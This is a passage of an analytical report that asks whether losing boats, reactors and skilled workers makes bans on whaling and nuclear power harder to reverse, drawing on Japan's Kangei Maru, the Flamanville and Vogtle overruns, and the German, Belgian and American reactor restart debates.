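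The industry's political influence didn't shrink in proportion to its workforce either. Taiji, the best-known whaling town, had one boat and six whalers by 2018. But its mayor had close ties to Toshihiro Nikai, then secretary-general of the governing party, who represented the area in parliament and had made a return to commercial whaling his life's work. Whaling had become a symbol of resistance to foreign pressure, which could attract political support that six jobs alone would not. The models of lobbying in the previous section don't capture this effect, because in them an industry's influence depends on its size and profits.

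### A new factory ship for a market that had mostly gone

By 2021 the Nisshin Maru was worn out, and Kyodo Senpaku had to decide whether to replace it. This was the closest modern whaling has come to a direct test of what capacity costs, because the company had to pay for the largest piece of equipment any returning industry would need, although it didn't have to rebuild a lost industry.

The commercial case for a new ship was poor. It would cost about $55 million, more than twice the Japanese whaling industry's annual sales, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan's Last Whaling Mother Ship May Cost Too Much to Replace* (2021). The government had recently replaced Kyodo Senpaku's subsidies with loans of about $9 million a year. Some anti-whaling campaigners were pleased when Kyodo Senpaku decided to order the ship, because they expected the debt to put the company out of business.

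Demand was also low. In fiscal 2020 Japan consumed 2,000 tons of whale meat, less than 1% of the 1962 peak. The wholesale value of all whale meat in fiscal 2021 was 2.8 billion yen, while the industry received 5.1 billion yen in subsidies. Kyodo Senpaku's meat sold for about 1,100 yen a kilogram, and the company needed 1,200 yen to make a profit without support. A senior official at the Fisheries Agency told Kobashiri that the industry could not survive without government help.

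The company went ahead, planning to pay with loans, crowdfunding and income from chartering out its ships for other work. The Kangei Maru, completed in March 2024, cost 7.5 billion yen, or about $48 million (Takenaka and Bateman 2024; Ryall gives 7.6 billion yen). That is about 2.7 years of the entire industry's wholesale sales at 2021 prices, but a year and a half of subsidies would also have covered it. A government that wants whaling to continue can therefore easily fund a ship that looks ruinously expensive for the company.

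The cost looks even smaller when spread over the ship's life. Kyodo Senpaku expects to use the Kangei Maru for at least thirty years, so the original estimate of $55 million comes to less than $2 million a year before interest. The Nisshin Maru was costing $6–7 million a year to maintain. A new ship also needs maintenance, but probably less, so a company that had decided to keep whaling could reasonably see replacing the old ship as cheaper.

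Accounts differ on when the Nisshin Maru retired. It was still processing whales in June 2022, when its crew took the year's first Bryde's whale aboard, so any earlier date is wrong. Ryall, writing in spring 2024, dates its retirement to November 2023, which fits the rest of the record. Japan was therefore without a working factory ship for only about six months before the Kangei Maru left on its first hunt in May 2024.

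Kyodo Senpaku had its new ship built with the range to reach the Antarctic. The company's president, Hideki Tokoro, has ruled out going there for as long as the company is whaling commercially, because the voyage costs too much. He added that the ship would go if the government ordered it to, for example in a food crisis. An earlier company spokesman also argued for keeping a small fleet as insurance, recalling that whale meat had helped to feed Japan after the war. Running costs therefore keep even the one company with a suitable ship and a trained crew out of the Antarctic, and they would still be an obstacle for anyone else who rebuilt a fleet.

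In August 2026 the Kangei Maru was still the world's only whaling factory ship, and had caught 70 whales on its previous voyage, according to the Japanese television report *世界唯一の捕鯨母船「関鯨丸」博多港初入港* (KBC, 2026). It was visiting the port of Hakata to persuade more people to eat whale meat, with 1,000 whale croquettes for the first visitors (Fukuoka Now, *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut*, 2026), which suggests that what its operator mainly lacks is customers.

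### Applying the three tests

Whaling passes the decay test, though less completely than the table suggests. Britain and the Netherlands lost their Antarctic industries, Norway lost its factory ships, and Japan lost its larger coastal boats. But one Japanese company kept a factory ship and its crew working, so pelagic whaling has never reached strong decline. A country that wanted to resume it could probably still hire people who know how. Finding them would become much harder if the Kangei Maru stopped sailing and its crew retired.

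The cost of resuming whaling depends on what a country kept. Norway and Iceland could use boats they already had. A country starting with nothing would need a factory ship, at around $50 million, as well as catchers and a trained crew. That could easily deter a private company, especially at the price Japanese whale meat fetches, but it would hardly deter a determined government. Ayukawa gives some idea of how quickly willing whalers can rebuild. The 2011 tsunami destroyed its whaling station and boats, but the whaling company there rebuilt the station with its own money and was working again in 2012. Its whalers had not had time to lose their skills, however, so the cost of replacing lost skill remains unknown.

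The case fails the decision test. Britain and the Netherlands have shown no sign of wanting to resume whaling, so the price of a new fleet did not affect their decisions. Japan did want to resume, but concern for its reputation held it back for thirty years, even though it still had a fleet at sea. Kyodo Senpaku paid the full price of a new factory ship even though the market was shrinking and opponents hoped the debt would ruin the company.

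All three countries that resumed commercial whaling had kept boats and crews, and no country that lost its whole industry has returned. This seems to support the idea that losing capacity makes a ban last, but wanting to resume is also a reason to keep the boats. Japan preserved its fleet because it hoped to hunt commercially again, whereas British companies sold their ships when whaling became unprofitable. With so few countries, we can't tell whether those that lost their fleets stayed out because of the cost or because they had no wish to return.

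Iceland may soon provide a better test. If parliament passes the ban and Hvalur scraps its two catcher boats, a later government that supports whaling would have to find new boats and train new crews for a hunt that a third of the public now favours. Observers could then see whether the cost deterred that government. If Hvalur maintains the boats, as it did during the last long pause, Iceland could resume whaling within a season or two of repeal.

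## Why was it so hard to build reactors again after a long gap?

The United States, France and Britain each went well over a decade without starting a new nuclear power station, and the projects that ended those gaps ran years late and far over budget. None of the three had a general national ban; orders stopped for economic, regulatory and political reasons. These cases can therefore show how capacity decays and how slow and expensive rebuilding can be, but not whether the decay would have made a ban last.

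### Why building stopped

American utilities stopped ordering reactors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but finished many already under construction. By the 1990s, France's state-controlled utility, EDF, had more nuclear capacity than it needed. It still wanted to build one reactor of a new design, the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), but could not get the government to agree in 1999. Britain completed its last reactor, Sizewell B, in 1995 and did not pour the first reactor concrete at the next site, Hinkley Point C, until 2018.

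All three countries kept running the reactors they had. Operators, fuel suppliers and maintenance crews stayed in work, and only the building of new plants stopped.

### What the builders had lost

American universities produced 1,408 nuclear engineering graduates in 1979 and 345 in 2001, according to the Energy Futures Initiative's *The U.S. Nuclear Energy Enterprise* (2017). The number rose through the 2000s, after Congress offered loan guarantees and tax credits for new plants. Several universities reopened courses they had closed. Degree programmes can evidently recover within a few years once students expect jobs.

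Factories recovered less easily. More than 700 American companies still supplied the nuclear industry in 2017, mostly because existing reactors needed parts and services. But American firms no longer made reactor pressure vessels (the thick steel vessels that hold the core), steam generators or pressurizers. The Energy Futures Initiative had a reason to stress these gaps, since it was arguing for federal support. Builders could fill some of the gaps by buying abroad, as they did with the South Korean pressure vessels for the new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. A country that stops building reactors alone can rely on suppliers in countries that continued, which would be impossible if every country had stopped.

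The fullest account of lost skill comes from France. In 2019 EDF's chairman asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out why the EPR reactor project at Flamanville had gone so wrong. His report, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz 2019), describes a "generalised" loss of competence. Work on the previous French reactor had begun in 1991, 16 years before the first concrete was poured at Flamanville. In the meantime, experienced specialists had retired, and those who remained had not practised the skills used only in construction.

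EDF had lost some of its ability to manage a very large building site, and its design offices sometimes issued specifications that no manufacturer could meet. Component makers had lost the most expertise where nuclear orders had shrunk or disappeared. At a factory in Chalon-Saint-Marcel that makes heavy reactor components, a long shortage of work had badly eroded the staff's know-how. Inspectors had also lost competence, and were often so occupied with paperwork that they stopped watching the manual work closely.

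Folz identifies welding as the worst weakness. Some firms lacked the necessary skills, and there were too few qualified welders. In 2010 the reactor's manufacturer, Areva NP, found defects in 80% of the welds that joined fittings to the lid of the pressure vessel, and the repairs lasted until 2015. Welds on the brackets for the main crane passed inspection but turned out to be full of defects, which delayed the project by more than a year. Between 2013 and 2016 welders working on the main steam pipes failed to reach the quality that EDF had promised the safety regulator. Eight of those welds were very hard to reach, and the regulator insisted that EDF repair them before starting the reactor.

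Heavy forging also caused problems. A forge at Le Creusot had made the domed ends of the pressure vessel, and tests in 2014 found too much carbon in the steel. The manufacturer had to carry out about 1,700 tests and measurements on three similar pieces, destroying them in the process, to show that the domed ends were safe to use.

France ran 58 reactors during the gap, and EDF overhauled each one every ten years, but this work didn't preserve the skills needed to build a new one. An industry can therefore stay large and busy with closely related work while losing part of its capacity. If a ban leaves dual-use capacity in place, the expertise that survives depends on which skills the permitted work uses.

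### What the new projects cost

Vogtle's owners chose the AP1000, a new design from the American company Westinghouse, and began building two of them in 2013. Faulty components and defects in parts built off-site delayed the work, and Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017. The owners took over construction and finished in 2024, seven years late and at a cost of $36.8 billion, according to Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution puts the total at around $35 billion, up from an original estimate of $14 billion. S&P Global (2024) explains that the total is hard to establish because several owners financed the project separately and Westinghouse's bankruptcy brought in $3.7 billion.

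Two more AP1000s were under construction at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. Their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

Flamanville 3 loaded its first fuel in May 2024, 12 years late, and began supplying the grid that December. *La filière EPR* (2025), a report by France's state auditors, the Cour des comptes, puts the total cost at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, including interest and the owner's other costs. The table's figure for Flamanville covers construction only. The table also includes Taishan, in southern China, where two reactors of the same design were built over roughly the same period.

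| Project | First concrete | Planned time to build | Actual time | Planned cost | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | 2013 | about 4 years | more than 10 years each | $14 billion | $35–37 billion |
| Flamanville 3 | December 2007 | 54 months | 17 years, to grid connection | €3.3 billion (2005 prices) | €13.2 billion (2015 prices) |
| Taishan 1 and 2 | 2009 and 2010 | 52 months | 110 and 113 months | 60 billion yuan | 95 billion yuan |

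### How much of this was lost skill?

The inquiries agree that lost skill mattered. The Cour des comptes lists it among the major causes of Flamanville's failure, along with EDF's poor control over its suppliers. The Assemblée nationale's *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*, a record of a parliamentary hearing, attributes the defective welds partly to lost industrial skills. But this explanation is convenient for EDF, because it shifts blame onto subcontractors and the politicians who had stopped reactor orders. Several other causes would have produced large overruns anyway.

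A large part of the delay at Flamanville 3 came from the original schedule of 54 months, which EDF had never come close to meeting. Before the gap, its first reactor of the previous design had taken 142 months from first concrete to fuel loading, and the last of that series had taken 98. Flamanville took about 197 months, so it was about twelve years late against the plan but only four and a half years slower than the first reactor of the previous series. That comparison makes Flamanville look a little better than it should, because EDF had surplus capacity in the 1990s and less reason to hurry. But even in busier times, the first reactor of an earlier series had taken 100 months to enter service.

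EDF had also barely begun the detailed engineering when it approved the project in 2006. It expected the engineering to take 5 million hours, but it took about 22 million, and engineers made some 4,500 changes. The plant was also more complicated than the previous design, with 1.8 times as much concrete and four independent sets of safety systems instead of two. EDF had no full-time project director until 2015.

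Regulation also changed during construction. France issued new rules for nuclear pressure equipment in December 2005, and manufacturers, inspectors and the regulator disagreed for years about what the rules required while factories were already making the parts. The 2011 Fukushima accident had little effect by comparison, leading to a local crisis centre and otherwise only minor additions.

EDF tried to divide the overrun by cause, using its 2015 estimates. Combining its figures for contracts and engineering, about a third of the increase came from larger quantities and added work, and about 14% from new regulatory demands. Delays, mishaps and the difficulties of building the first plant of its kind caused the other 53%. Folz warns that this breakdown is imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. It has no category for lost skill, but most of the cost of bad welds and poor site management would fall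 into the last group, along with problems that any new design would have. Lost skill could therefore explain at most about half of the increase up to 2015, unless EDF grossly underestimated the quantities because it had forgotten how to plan a reactor. Later overruns came very largely from delays and mishaps, so the share for the finished plant could be higher.

Experience plays a smaller role in American estimates. The Department of Energy's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* shows how the cost of a reactor could fall from 100 for the first of its kind to about 35 for later ones. Avoiding rework and delay saves about 35, a standard design 15, an experienced workforce 10 and bulk orders 5. But the department also says that rework depends partly on how proficient the builders are, so some of the largest saving also comes from skill.

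### Costs were rising before the gap

Reactors mostly did not get cheaper even while countries were building them regularly, which suggests that lost skill is not the whole explanation. Arnulf Grubler (2010) found in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* that the cost per kilowatt of French capacity rose in real terms as the programme went on, even though France had one national utility and standard designs. Official accounts published later showed a smaller rise.

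Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in the United States, where later plants of a given design cost more than the first. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, they traced over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in containment building costs. At recent plants, workers completed as little as a thirteenth of the work per hour that the industry had expected. Lost skill could explain this low output, but so could crews waiting for drawings or parts.

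Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much less in some countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. This would support the view that steady building keeps costs down, but critics including Grubler objected that the study left out interest during construction and relied on Korean figures that outsiders had not verified. Leaving out interest matters a lot for slow projects. According to the Department of Energy's figures, interest at 5% adds $22 to every $100 of construction cost if the work takes five years, and $50 if it takes ten.

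### Countries that kept building

South Korea limited itself to a few designs, built reactors in pairs and left little time between projects, so the same workers and suppliers could move from one to the next. The Department of Energy credits these practices with bringing the cost down to about $2,300 a kilowatt before interest. Vogtle cost more than $16,000 a kilowatt including interest. Interest and lower Korean wages explain some of the difference, but far from all of it.

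China is a better comparison because it built the same designs as France and the United States. It had plenty of qualified welders because it had been building reactors steadily since about 2000 and had several other sites active at the same time as Taishan. The two reactors at Taishan together cost about as much as EDF then expected to spend on the single reactor at Flamanville.

Yet Taishan finished about five years late and cost about 60% more than planned, so even an industry that builds reactors regularly can miss an EPR schedule badly. The Chinese builders also had advantages besides skill. They started almost two years after Flamanville and could learn from its early mistakes, their site was more spacious, and they could take parts from the second reactor when the first one needed them. Folz particularly emphasizes the project team, which was based at the site from the start and kept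 the same senior managers throughout.

The AP1000 gives even less support to the idea that lost skill was decisive. China's first AP1000s, begun in 2009, took about nine years to build, only about a year less than Vogtle's. Experienced builders therefore had most of the same delay with the same new design, although the Americans started four years later and should have been able to learn from them. Lost skill probably affected Vogtle's cost more than its construction time, and probably had more effect at Flamanville than at Vogtle.

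### The second reactor was cheaper

The two Vogtle reactors show how quickly a workforce can improve. The second was about 30% more efficient to build than the first and 20% cheaper, according to the Department of Energy's *5 Ways the U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Is Evolving in 2024* (2024). It came into service only nine months later. Vogtle began with an incomplete design, immature suppliers and untrained workers. By the end, the design was complete, the suppliers were in place, and the project had trained more than 30,000 people.

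Crews on any large site learn from building the first reactor, whether or not the industry had lost skills beforehand. That 20% therefore doesn't measure how much lost skill had returned. Builders started the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in the 1970s, with no gap before it, and its second and third reactors still cost 40–45% less than the first. At Taishan, by contrast, the second reactor took three months longer than the first.

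Crews can also easily lose what they learn. In September 2024, months after Vogtle was finished, no American utility had signed a contract for another reactor, so the workers had no similar project to move to. The Department of Energy estimates that suppliers need firm orders for five to ten reactors of one design before they will invest in new factories. At Flamanville, some contractors refused to hire staff or buy equipment because they saw no further orders coming. Restarting an industry with a single project is especially expensive because its budget has to cover training and factories that may have no later use.

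### Hiring for the next reactors

The American government now wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. Vinoski and Hiatt (2026), in *The Nuclear Workforce*, estimate that the industry employed 8,200 to 9,100 skilled tradespeople in 2025 and will need 16,000 to 21,500 by 2030, as construction begins on a series of AP1000 reactors. Welders and pipefitters can come from other industries, but nuclear quality rules limit how many can start straight away. Data centres, chip factories and shipyards are competing for the same people. Reactor operators need 18 to 24 months of training to get a licence. Vinoski and Hiatt conclude that the country may have to accept a longer timetable. Their forecast depends on how many projects go ahead, including restarts of closed reactors, so the need could be much smaller.

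France plans six reactors of a simplified design, the EPR2. EDF has bought the companies that make its reactor components and turbines, and the industry set up a training body in 2021. The Cour des comptes still judged in January 2025 that the industry was "far from ready". The industry, which had about 200,000 workers, expects to need about 100,000 recruits by 2033, roughly half of them to replace people who retire or leave. Between early 2022 and late 2023, EDF's cost estimate for the six reactors rose by 30%, to €67.4 billion in 2020 prices, and the expected start of the first one slipped from 2036 to 2038. Nobody had yet poured reactor concrete, so poor welding can't have caused the increase or the delay. The design was still incomplete, as Flamanville's had been.

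### Did the cost change anyone's decision?

Of these cases, V.C. Summer comes closest to passing the decision test. Its owners wanted new reactors, discovered what building them would cost, and gave up. Vogtle's owners had the same design and contractor and faced the same bankruptcy, but they carried on. They had federal loan guarantees and a state regulator that let Georgia Power, the largest owner, charge customers in advance. Fortune (2023) reports that the regulator's chair, Tricia Pridemore, defended the project partly because it had increased American nuclear know-how. The high cost of resuming stopped only the project with weaker political and financial support.

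Vogtle also seems to have discouraged other utilities for several years. Many potential customers told the Department of Energy that they needed some protection against overruns before committing to a new reactor. By 2024 interest in the AP1000 had revived. The department's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024) reports that utilities said they valued a design that had already been built and had suppliers and a workforce. The money spent on Vogtle had restored some of the missing capacity, which made other utilities more willing to consider building.

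In France, the risk of losing expertise was a reason to build sooner. EDF did not need the electricity when it planned the Flamanville reactor in the early 2000s, but it expected to start replacing its oldest reactors around 2020 and wanted to maintain the industry's skills until then. It later told the Cour des comptes, France's national auditor, that this had been one of the project's main purposes. Although Flamanville was ten years late and still unfinished in 2022, the French government announced the six new reactors that year.

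## Can a country that closed its reactors still change course?

Germany and Belgium both passed laws to end nuclear power, and the leaders of both countries now wish they had kept more of it. Belgium has repealed its law and is negotiating to buy all of the country's reactors, including five that have already closed. Germany is still dismantling its reactors. Because these are legal bans, they are a better test of whether lost capacity can make a ban last than the gaps in American, French and British reactor building. Dismantling has made returning to nuclear power more expensive in Germany, but commercial and political obstacles might well have prevented a restart anyway.

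### What happens after a reactor closes

On the day a reactor shuts down for good, it is physically the same as one that has stopped for maintenance. The operator then goes through roughly five steps, some of which overlap.

| Step | What the operator does | What a return would take |
|---|---|---|
| Defuelling | Moves the fuel to a cooling pool and later to dry storage | New fuel, made to order |
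| Loss of the operating licence | Stops testing and maintaining systems that only a running reactor needs | A new licence, and proof that the old equipment is still sound |
| Decontamination | Flushes the cooling circuit with chemicals to remove radioactive deposits | Inspection of the flushed metal, and possibly repairs |
| Removal of large components | Cuts out pumps, pipes, steam generators and finally the reactor vessel | Replacements built to nuclear standards, with long waits for the largest |
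| Demolition | Clears the buildings and frees the site | In effect, a new power station |

Restarting a closed plant usually becomes very expensive once large components have been removed, though it depends on which ones. Owners of working plants sometimes replace pumps and even steam generators, but the reactor vessel is much harder to replace. In *Rückbau und Möglichkeit der Reaktivierung der bayerischen Atomkraftwerke* (2025), Bavaria's environment ministry saw no safety reason against reusing the vessels at two closed plants, Isar 2 and Gundremmingen C.

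Equipment can also become unusable before anyone removes it. Baden-Württemberg's environment ministry explained why in August 2026, in its reply to a motion by two state legislators (Rothweiler and Boutakoglou 2026, *Stopp des Rückbaus und anschließende Wiederinbetriebnahme der Kernkraftwerke*). Once a reactor has closed, many parts no longer have a safety function, so the operator stops the strict tests and maintenance that guaranteed their quality. Anyone who wanted to reuse an old pipe would have to prove that it was still good enough, even if nobody had touched it.

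How long a closed reactor stays repairable depends largely on the law. Germany requires owners to start dismantling without delay. An industry association's guide to dismantling, KernD (2022), allowed four to five years for licensing and at least ten for the work itself. The last three German reactors closed in April 2023 and had their dismantling licences by September 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus*. American rules give owners up to 60 years to decommission a plant, which can stand idle for much of that time. A closed American reactor may therefore stay repairable for much longer than a German one.

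### How far Germany has gone

Germany has reversed a phase-out before. Around 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear power, and in 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives. The reactors were still running, so a change in the law was enough. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Merkel closed eight reactors immediately and set the end of 2022 as the deadline for the rest. Because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the last three (Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2) ran until 15 April 2023.

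Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party (CDU/CSU) opposed that closure. While in opposition, they asked parliament to stop the dismantling of the last three reactors until a new government could decide their future (Regensburger Nachrichten's *Union will den Rückbau der Atomkraftwerke stoppen*). The day after winning the February 2025 election, Merz called a moratorium on dismantling "necessary", but added that reactors could not be switched on and off like a desk lamp (Clean Energy Wire's *Germany’s former reactor operators lukewarm on Merz’s nuclear “dismantling moratorium” idea*). Dismantling continued, and in March 2026 Merz, by then chancellor, said that rolling back the exit was not possible and that he regretted this, according to the German broadcaster DW.

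By then the plants were in very different states. PreussenElektra flushed the cooling circuit of its Isar 2 reactor in 2024 and had removed the main coolant pumps by the end of that year. At Neckarwestheim 2, workers were removing the pumps and main coolant pipes in August 2026. Philippsburg 2, which closed at the end of 2019, no longer has fuel or cooling towers. A converter station that brings in wind power from northern Germany now stands on the site, and the owner, EnBW, is adding a large battery. PreussenElektra is also considering new uses for the Isar site, perhaps including nuclear fusion (ntv's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage* (2026)).

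The time since a reactor closed is therefore a poor guide to how much of it is left. Gundremmingen C closed 16 months before Isar 2, but as of March 2025 its owner did not plan to flush the reactor circuit until 2029. The plant's cooling towers, however, were demolished in October 2025.

Some skilled workers also remain. In March 2025 the operator still had about 220 full-time employees at Isar 2 and just over 400 at Gundremmingen. German owners could also look for people who know the design in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina, where similar reactors are running or under construction. But dismantling a reactor is different work from operating one, so the number of employees doesn't show how many could still run a reactor.

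### What a restart would cost

KernD, the German nuclear association, has campaigned for a restart since early 2025. In *Electricity base load security, competitive electricity prices and independence*, it argues that up to six reactors could return to service within three to five years. It estimated that each restart would cost €1–3 billion, depending on how far dismantling had gone, as World Nuclear News reported in *German nuclear association calls for restart of reactors*.

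The Radiant Energy Group, a Chicago think tank, published a more ambitious estimate with the German campaign group Nuklearia in June 2026. They concluded that up to 14 reactors could return if dismantling stopped and preparations began in January 2027. Several former heads of German nuclear plants cited the study in a letter to the chancellor, described in World Nuclear News's *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*. Schmidt, Holm and colleagues (2026), members of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), give Radiant's total cost as about €19 billion for 12 gigawatts, or roughly nine large reactors, in their parliamentary question *Aktueller Stand des Rückbaus deutscher Kernkraftwerke*.

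| Who | Estimate | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| KernD | Up to six reactors, €1–3 billion each, three to five years | Members such as Framatome and Westinghouse could win the work |
| Radiant and Nuklearia | Up to 14 reactors, about €19 billion for 12 gigawatts | Nuklearia campaigns for nuclear power |
| Bavaria's environment ministry | Isar 2 only, several billion euros, three to four years | The state's premier had promised to try to keep Isar 2 running |
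| EnBW, a former operator | "Many years and enormous investment" to reverse dismantling | Has a legal duty to dismantle, and could have to carry the risk of a restart |

None of these is an independent engineering study. Bavaria's ministry admitted in *Pläne zur Wiederinbetriebnahme des AKW Isar II* (2024) that its figures were "first rough" estimates and that it had no written expert opinion on whether a restart was possible. A few months later it declined to give a new figure, because the law would have to change before it could make a sound estimate.

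Radiant's estimates are still useful for comparing one plant with another. Rothweiler and Boutakoglou, who are also AfD members, quote €1.7 billion and 47 months to restart Neckarwestheim 2, and €4.4 billion and 63 months for Philippsburg 2. The two reactors are similar in size, but Philippsburg 2 closed over three years earlier and has lost much more of its equipment. So even according to people who want a restart, further dismantling can make one about two and a half times as expensive.

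The increase would not necessarily rule out a restart. Radiant expects electricity from Philippsburg 2 to cost €55–66 per megawatt-hour, depending on the cost of capital, compared with a German wholesale price of about €90 in 2025. But that margin would disappear if the work cost much more than planned, as it did at Flamanville. The Greens cited Flamanville when the Bundestag's environment committee discussed a restart in May 2026. They also complained that the optimistic figures all came from lobby groups and none from operators, according to the committee's report (Aeikens, Schmidt and colleagues 2026, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht*).

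### What is stopping Germany?

Dismantling makes it harder but not impossible to restart a reactor. Bavaria's ministry wrote in December 2024 that a restart would cost more the longer dismantling went on, but that there was no point of no return apart from cost. EnBW describes the state of its own plants as practically irreversible. The two descriptions are compatible, because a company can treat a step as irreversible when it is only too expensive to undo.

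Parliament ended the reactors' right to operate, and a later parliament could restore it with an ordinary majority. Safety law may be a harder legal obstacle. In an opinion hosted by an anti-nuclear group, Renneberg (2025) argues that the old plants could regain their operating rights only if they met today's safety standards, and says they do not. The SPD adds that the last three reactors had gone 14 years without a full periodic safety review when they closed. KernD says a restart would not compromise safety. Parliament could pass a law with easier conditions, but it would then have to defend weaker standards than it applies now.

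Germany's former nuclear operators have little commercial reason to restart their reactors. According to the government's latest report, they can meet their dismantling obligations over the next three financial years (the Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt* (2026)). A restart would replace this predictable work with a large investment that another government could shut down. German nuclear policy has changed direction twice since 2000, and the risk of another change raises the return an investor should demand.

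E.ON, the parent company of PreussenElektra, said in November 2024 that restarting Germany's reactors would not be economical (Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear plant operator rejects ideas to restart Germany’s reactors on economical grounds*). Three months later it said that "anything is possible" and that a restart was primarily a political question, but would also be technically difficult and take years. RWE, the former operator of the Emsland plant, cited regulatory, financial and staffing obstacles.

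While the ban remains in force, nobody can test whether reactivation would attract investors. The former plant managers think other investors would come forward if the law allowed it. Radiant likewise expects reactivation to attract investors without government support. KernD is less sure, and suggests that the state might own part of a new operating company. Baden-Württemberg's ministry, run by a Green minister, predicts that nobody would use a change in the law because the economics are so poor.

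To pass a repeal, the CDU/CSU would need either the SPD, its coalition partner, or the AfD. The SPD opposes one, and Merz has ruled out working with the AfD. This obstacle remained firm in May 2026, when the environment committee rejected an AfD motion to stop dismantling immediately and have a commission of experts examine each plant and estimate the cost of restarting it. The CDU/CSU voted against the motion with the SPD, the Greens and the Left, even though the CDU/CSU had itself asked for a halt when in opposition. The SPD argued that a federal report from November 2025 already described the state of dismantling at each site, which was enough to show that the reactors could not return.

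The government therefore never worked out the cost that supposedly ruled out a restart. Merz may well believe that the reactors can no longer be saved, but saying so also spares him a dispute that could break up his coalition. In 2024 he gave both reasons, saying that a reversal needed "a societal consensus" and that a fresh start became less likely as time passed.

The companies provide better evidence for the decision test. Markus Krebber, RWE's chief executive, told analysts in November 2024 that there was clearly a case for extending the life of an existing plant, "but we have passed that point in Germany", according to S&P Global. This fits the theory that a firm may keep running a plant it would not pay to bring back. But Krebber was making a remark on an earnings call, not announcing a decision based on worked-out costs, and the obstacle RWE described existed at least partly from the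 moment of closure. His remark is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of closing a plant than for the effect of each further year of decay.

Germany also fits the idea that a ban weakens the lobby for its own repeal. The power companies still exist and have access to ministers, but they earn their money elsewhere and are not asking for their reactors back. Suppliers, retired managers and campaigners are asking instead, and think tanks have joined them. Most recently, R21's experts called in November 2026 for a bigger role for nuclear power (Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026)).

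### Belgium stopped the dismantling

Belgium's 2003 phase-out law covered all seven of its reactors and banned new ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government began negotiating with the owner, Engie's subsidiary Electrabel, to keep the two newest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. The state took a half share in the two reactors and assumed Engie's liability for nuclear waste in return for €15 billion. In 2025, each reactor shut down for about three months for inspection and maintenance, then returned to service. The work was quick partly because neither reactor had been through the steps that follow a permanent closure.

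In May 2025 Belgium's federal parliament repealed the 2003 nuclear phase-out law by a large majority. Two older reactors still closed that year, Tihange 1 in September and Doel 2 later, bringing the total closed to five. Repeal made it legal to invest in nuclear power again, but Engie still owned the plants and had planned for years to close them.

The government has since tried to remove that obstacle by buying the reactors. In late April 2026 it began negotiating to take over all seven, along with their staff, subsidiaries and dismantling obligations, and on 30 April it halted dismantling. The halt slows the closed reactors' deterioration during the talks, but it doesn't commit the government to restarting any of them. The government says it aims to run the existing reactors for longer and build new ones.

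The two sides in the talks missed targets of 1 October and 4 November, then gave themselves until 12 December 2026. They still disagree considerably about the price, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws for a compulsory takeover if the talks fail, The Brussels Times reports in *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

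Belgium's experience shows that a government can slow the rise in the cost of reversing a phase-out if it acts early and is willing to take over the risk. The German parties that wanted a moratorium never passed one. But Belgium's choice was also easier, because two of its reactors were still running and a large majority in its parliament supported repeal.

### Sweden and Italy

Sweden decided after a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but most of its reactors were still running that year, when parliament allowed new reactors to replace old ones. In 2023 parliament voted to remove the remaining limits on their number and location. The two reactors at Barsebäck, which closed in 1999 and 2005, did not reopen. Sweden could reverse its policy without them because it still had a working nuclear industry.

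Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl accident. A later government planned to build new ones, even though Italy had lost nearly all its capacity and rebuilding would have been slow and expensive. Voters stopped the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, rejecting it by a huge majority. The present government has again proposed a return to nuclear power, using new reactor designs rather than the old plants.

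### American plants that stayed in one piece

The best evidence that a closed reactor can reopen comes from the United States, where owners shut several plants for commercial reasons and have since begun work to restart three of them.

- **Palisades, Michigan**, closed in May 2022. Holtec bought it to dismantle it, then decided to restart it with a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion. In August 2025 the nuclear regulator restored the plant's permission to operate, but Holtec missed its target of restarting by the end of that year.
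- **Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania**, the undamaged neighbour of the reactor that had the 1979 accident, closed in 2019. In 2024 its owner, Constellation, announced a $1.6 billion restart and a 20-year contract to sell the power to Microsoft. By late 2025 it was aiming to restart in 2027, with a federal loan of $1 billion.
- **Duane Arnold, Iowa**, closed in 2020 after a storm damaged its cooling towers. In October 2025 its owner, NextEra, announced a plan to restart it in early 2029 and sell most of the power to Google.

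These reactors had lost their fuel and many of their staff, but their main components were still in place. Krebber said this was why Three Mile Island would be easier to restart than RWE's plants. An older case suggests that a long shutdown alone need not prevent a restart. Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama shut down in 1985 and restarted in 2007, after repairs that cost about $1.9 billion. Its owner had kept the operating licence and had already restarted the site's two other reactors in the 1990s.

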